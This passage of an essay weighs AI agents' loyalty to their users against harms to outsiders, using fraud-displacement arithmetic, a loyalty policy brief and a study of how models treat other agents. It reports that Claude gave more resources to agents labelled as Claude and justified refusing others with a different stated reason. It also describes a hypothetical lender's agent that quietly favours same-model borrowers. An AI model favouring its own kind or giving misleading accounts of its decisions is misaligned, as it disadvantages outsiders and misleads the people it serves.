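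The case of the last appointment differs because nobody is attacking anyone. A parent who books the last early slot for a child takes a benefit that another family wanted but had no prior claim to. McMahan accepts that partiality may properly affect how people share out certain benefits. An agent may therefore book the slot without finding out who else needs it. It would wrong others if it broke the rules of the queue, held spare slots that went unused, or pushed out someone who already had a booking. If a sicker patient ought to come first, the clinic has to arrange that, since the parent's agent cannot see who else is waiting.

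### What loyalty permits

Most current proposals about agents' duties concern duties to their users. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue in the Stanford University policy brief *Designing Loyalty* that the companies that build and run agents should owe users a duty of loyalty, as lawyers do to clients and doctors to patients. They worry that an agent will quietly serve its maker. They cite Amazon's shopping agent, which can buy from other shops without the customer leaving the app. Amazon has a reason to favour its own products and advertisers, and customers cannot see how the agent weighs these against the alternatives.

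The duty would have four parts:

- Companies would disclose commissions and other commercial ties that could affect an agent's choices.
- They would not steer users to their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
- They would use data from an agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to something else.
- They would get the user's explicit approval before certain high-stakes actions.

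The duty would fall on companies because software is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages. It would apply only while an agent acts on a user's behalf. Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with fields such as health care and finance, where similar duties already exist. They think disclosure is not enough because users rarely see the options an agent rejected.

All four obligations are owed to the user, so an agent could fulfil them and still divert every fraudster it encounters to somebody poorer. The brief also proposes that companies report harmful incidents, such as unauthorised actions or serious departures from instructions, to the Federal Trade Commission. An agent that did exactly what its user wanted, at a stranger's expense, would probably not trigger a report, and the stranger would not know there was anything to complain about.

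This is more a gap in the proposal than a flaw in loyalty. A lawyer must put a client first but may not lie to the court. Developers have begun to write comparable limits for their models. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its model Claude should behave, says Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) notes that, under the constitution, Claude should also bring the same values and judgment to dealing with other AI systems as with people. Under OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, a model should treat instructions in an outsider's message as information that it need not obey.

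These rules fit a seller, a receptionist or another agent, all of whom deal with the agent directly. They give less guidance about the person a fraudster calls next, who never has contact with it.

### How models treat agents they do not serve

Cassel and colleagues measured something close to consideration for outsiders, but in other AI models' favour rather than people's. They define welfare regard as a tendency to take others' good into account for its own sake, not because those others are useful. They could observe only behaviour that looked like welfare regard, since a model might share resources for many reasons. Whether AI models have any welfare is disputed, but agents increasingly deal with other people's agents, and how they treat those agents can affect the people who use them.

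The researchers put five models into seven settings. In one, a model had just enough time on a shared computer queue to finish its jobs when a second agent arrived, which could run nothing unless the model gave up some of its places. In another, a model working on its own task saw messages from an agent struggling with a mathematical proof. In others, a model managed a subordinate agent that received abusive comments, or had to design an experiment that might be bad for the model being tested.

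Averaged over all settings, Claude Opus 4.8 showed apparent regard 38% of the time, compared with 27% to 32% for the other four models. The ranking changed from task to task. Grok 4.3 gave up the most places in the queue but never comforted the struggling agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro offered that agent practical help in 29% of sessions, more often than any other model.

Responsibility seemed to matter, since Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 together comforted a subordinate 43% of the time but supported a struggling equal only 14% of the time. When Claude monitored conversations, it always stepped in to stop abuse if doing so left fewer than three other conversations unchecked, and stepped in less often as that number grew. It was also far more likely to abandon its own task for an agent that expressed strong distress than for one that expressed little or none.

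Those responses are at least defensible, but the effect of names is harder to justify. In a purchasing task, the researchers changed the label on the other agent without telling Claude which model it really was. Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 labelled as Claude 51% of the time, but to Claude labelled as GPT-5.5 only 15% of the time, even though it rated the two models as about equally capable. It usually said that sharing with an agent labelled as Claude was efficient, and that it refused agents with other labels because it had to focus on its own task. Gemini also favoured its own family on average, while Grok treated other Groks worse.

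Cassel and colleagues describe a hypothetical lender's agent that negotiates with borrowers' agents and gives better terms to those that run on the same model as it does. Some borrowers would then pay more because of which company's agent they had chosen, and the lender's agent might never mention this when explaining its decisions. This disadvantage would add to the gaps in access and quality that Sharp and colleagues call agentic inequality.

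The experiments are a poor guide to how agents treat people who have no agent. All the recipients were AI models, nearly all the tests involved a single pair, and companies have since released stronger models. Still, the findings give some reason to doubt that a model's general good nature will protect outsiders. Claude helped most when it was in charge of the other agent or when that agent showed distress. An agent that turns away a fraudster is not in charge of the person he calls next and never hears her distress.

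### One person's choice and a supplier's

There is a strong case for agents being loyal to their users even where this leaves outsiders worse off. People will not hand over their bank details and phone calls to an agent that might hold back for the sake of strangers. They also could not easily tell real concern for others from a company's excuse. For example, if a bank's agent declined to contest a fee, the bank could say that refunds raise costs for other customers, and the customer could not check. Weighing everyone's interests also requires knowledge that one agent lacks, such as whether the fraudster it blocks will call somebody else or give up.

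The case against unlimited loyalty comes from scale. In the first displacement example, 800 agents prevented 60 frauds among their principals and moved 30 to other people. Each principal moved less than 4% of one fraud a year, and it would be odd to blame any of them. A supplier with a million such customers would move 37,500 frauds a year. It would also have chosen the design that moved them, and could study the effect and change every copy with one update.

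McMahan's reasons for excusing a person who ducks also fit the supplier less well. The supplier is not in the fraudster's path, and it favours its customers because of a contract, which can require it to protect them but cannot cancel what it owes to everyone else. It is still easier to excuse than an agent that hands over a neighbour's number, because it does not direct the fraudster at anyone. But a company that knows its product diverts thousands of frauds onto other people each year, and could prevent this cheaply, has a weaker excuse than a person who ducks.

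The company could meet some of its obligations to unprotected people with little or no disadvantage to its customers. It could pass details of fraudsters' accounts to banks, which would protect people who have never heard of the company. It could also measure fraud among people who don't use its agent as well as those who do, and avoid advertising that depends on other people being easier targets.

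The choice is harder when protecting other people would make customers less safe. Suppose a supplier with a million customers can make its fraud detector loud or quiet. The loud version drives fraudsters away at once, which prevents 75,000 frauds a year among customers but moves 37,500 to other people. The quiet version keeps fraudsters wasting their time for longer, though a few more of them succeed. It prevents 70,000 frauds a year among customers and moves only 5,000 to other people. Overall, the quiet version results in 27,500 fewer frauds a year, but the supplier's own customers, who paid for protection, suffer 5,000 more.

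A strict duty of loyalty would require the loud version, while a duty to reduce total harm would require the quiet one, which adds half a percentage point to each customer's risk. The supplier could respect its customers' trust by offering both and explaining the difference. But most customers would probably choose the loud version, and the people who would face the displaced frauds would have no say unless regulators or the law gave them one.
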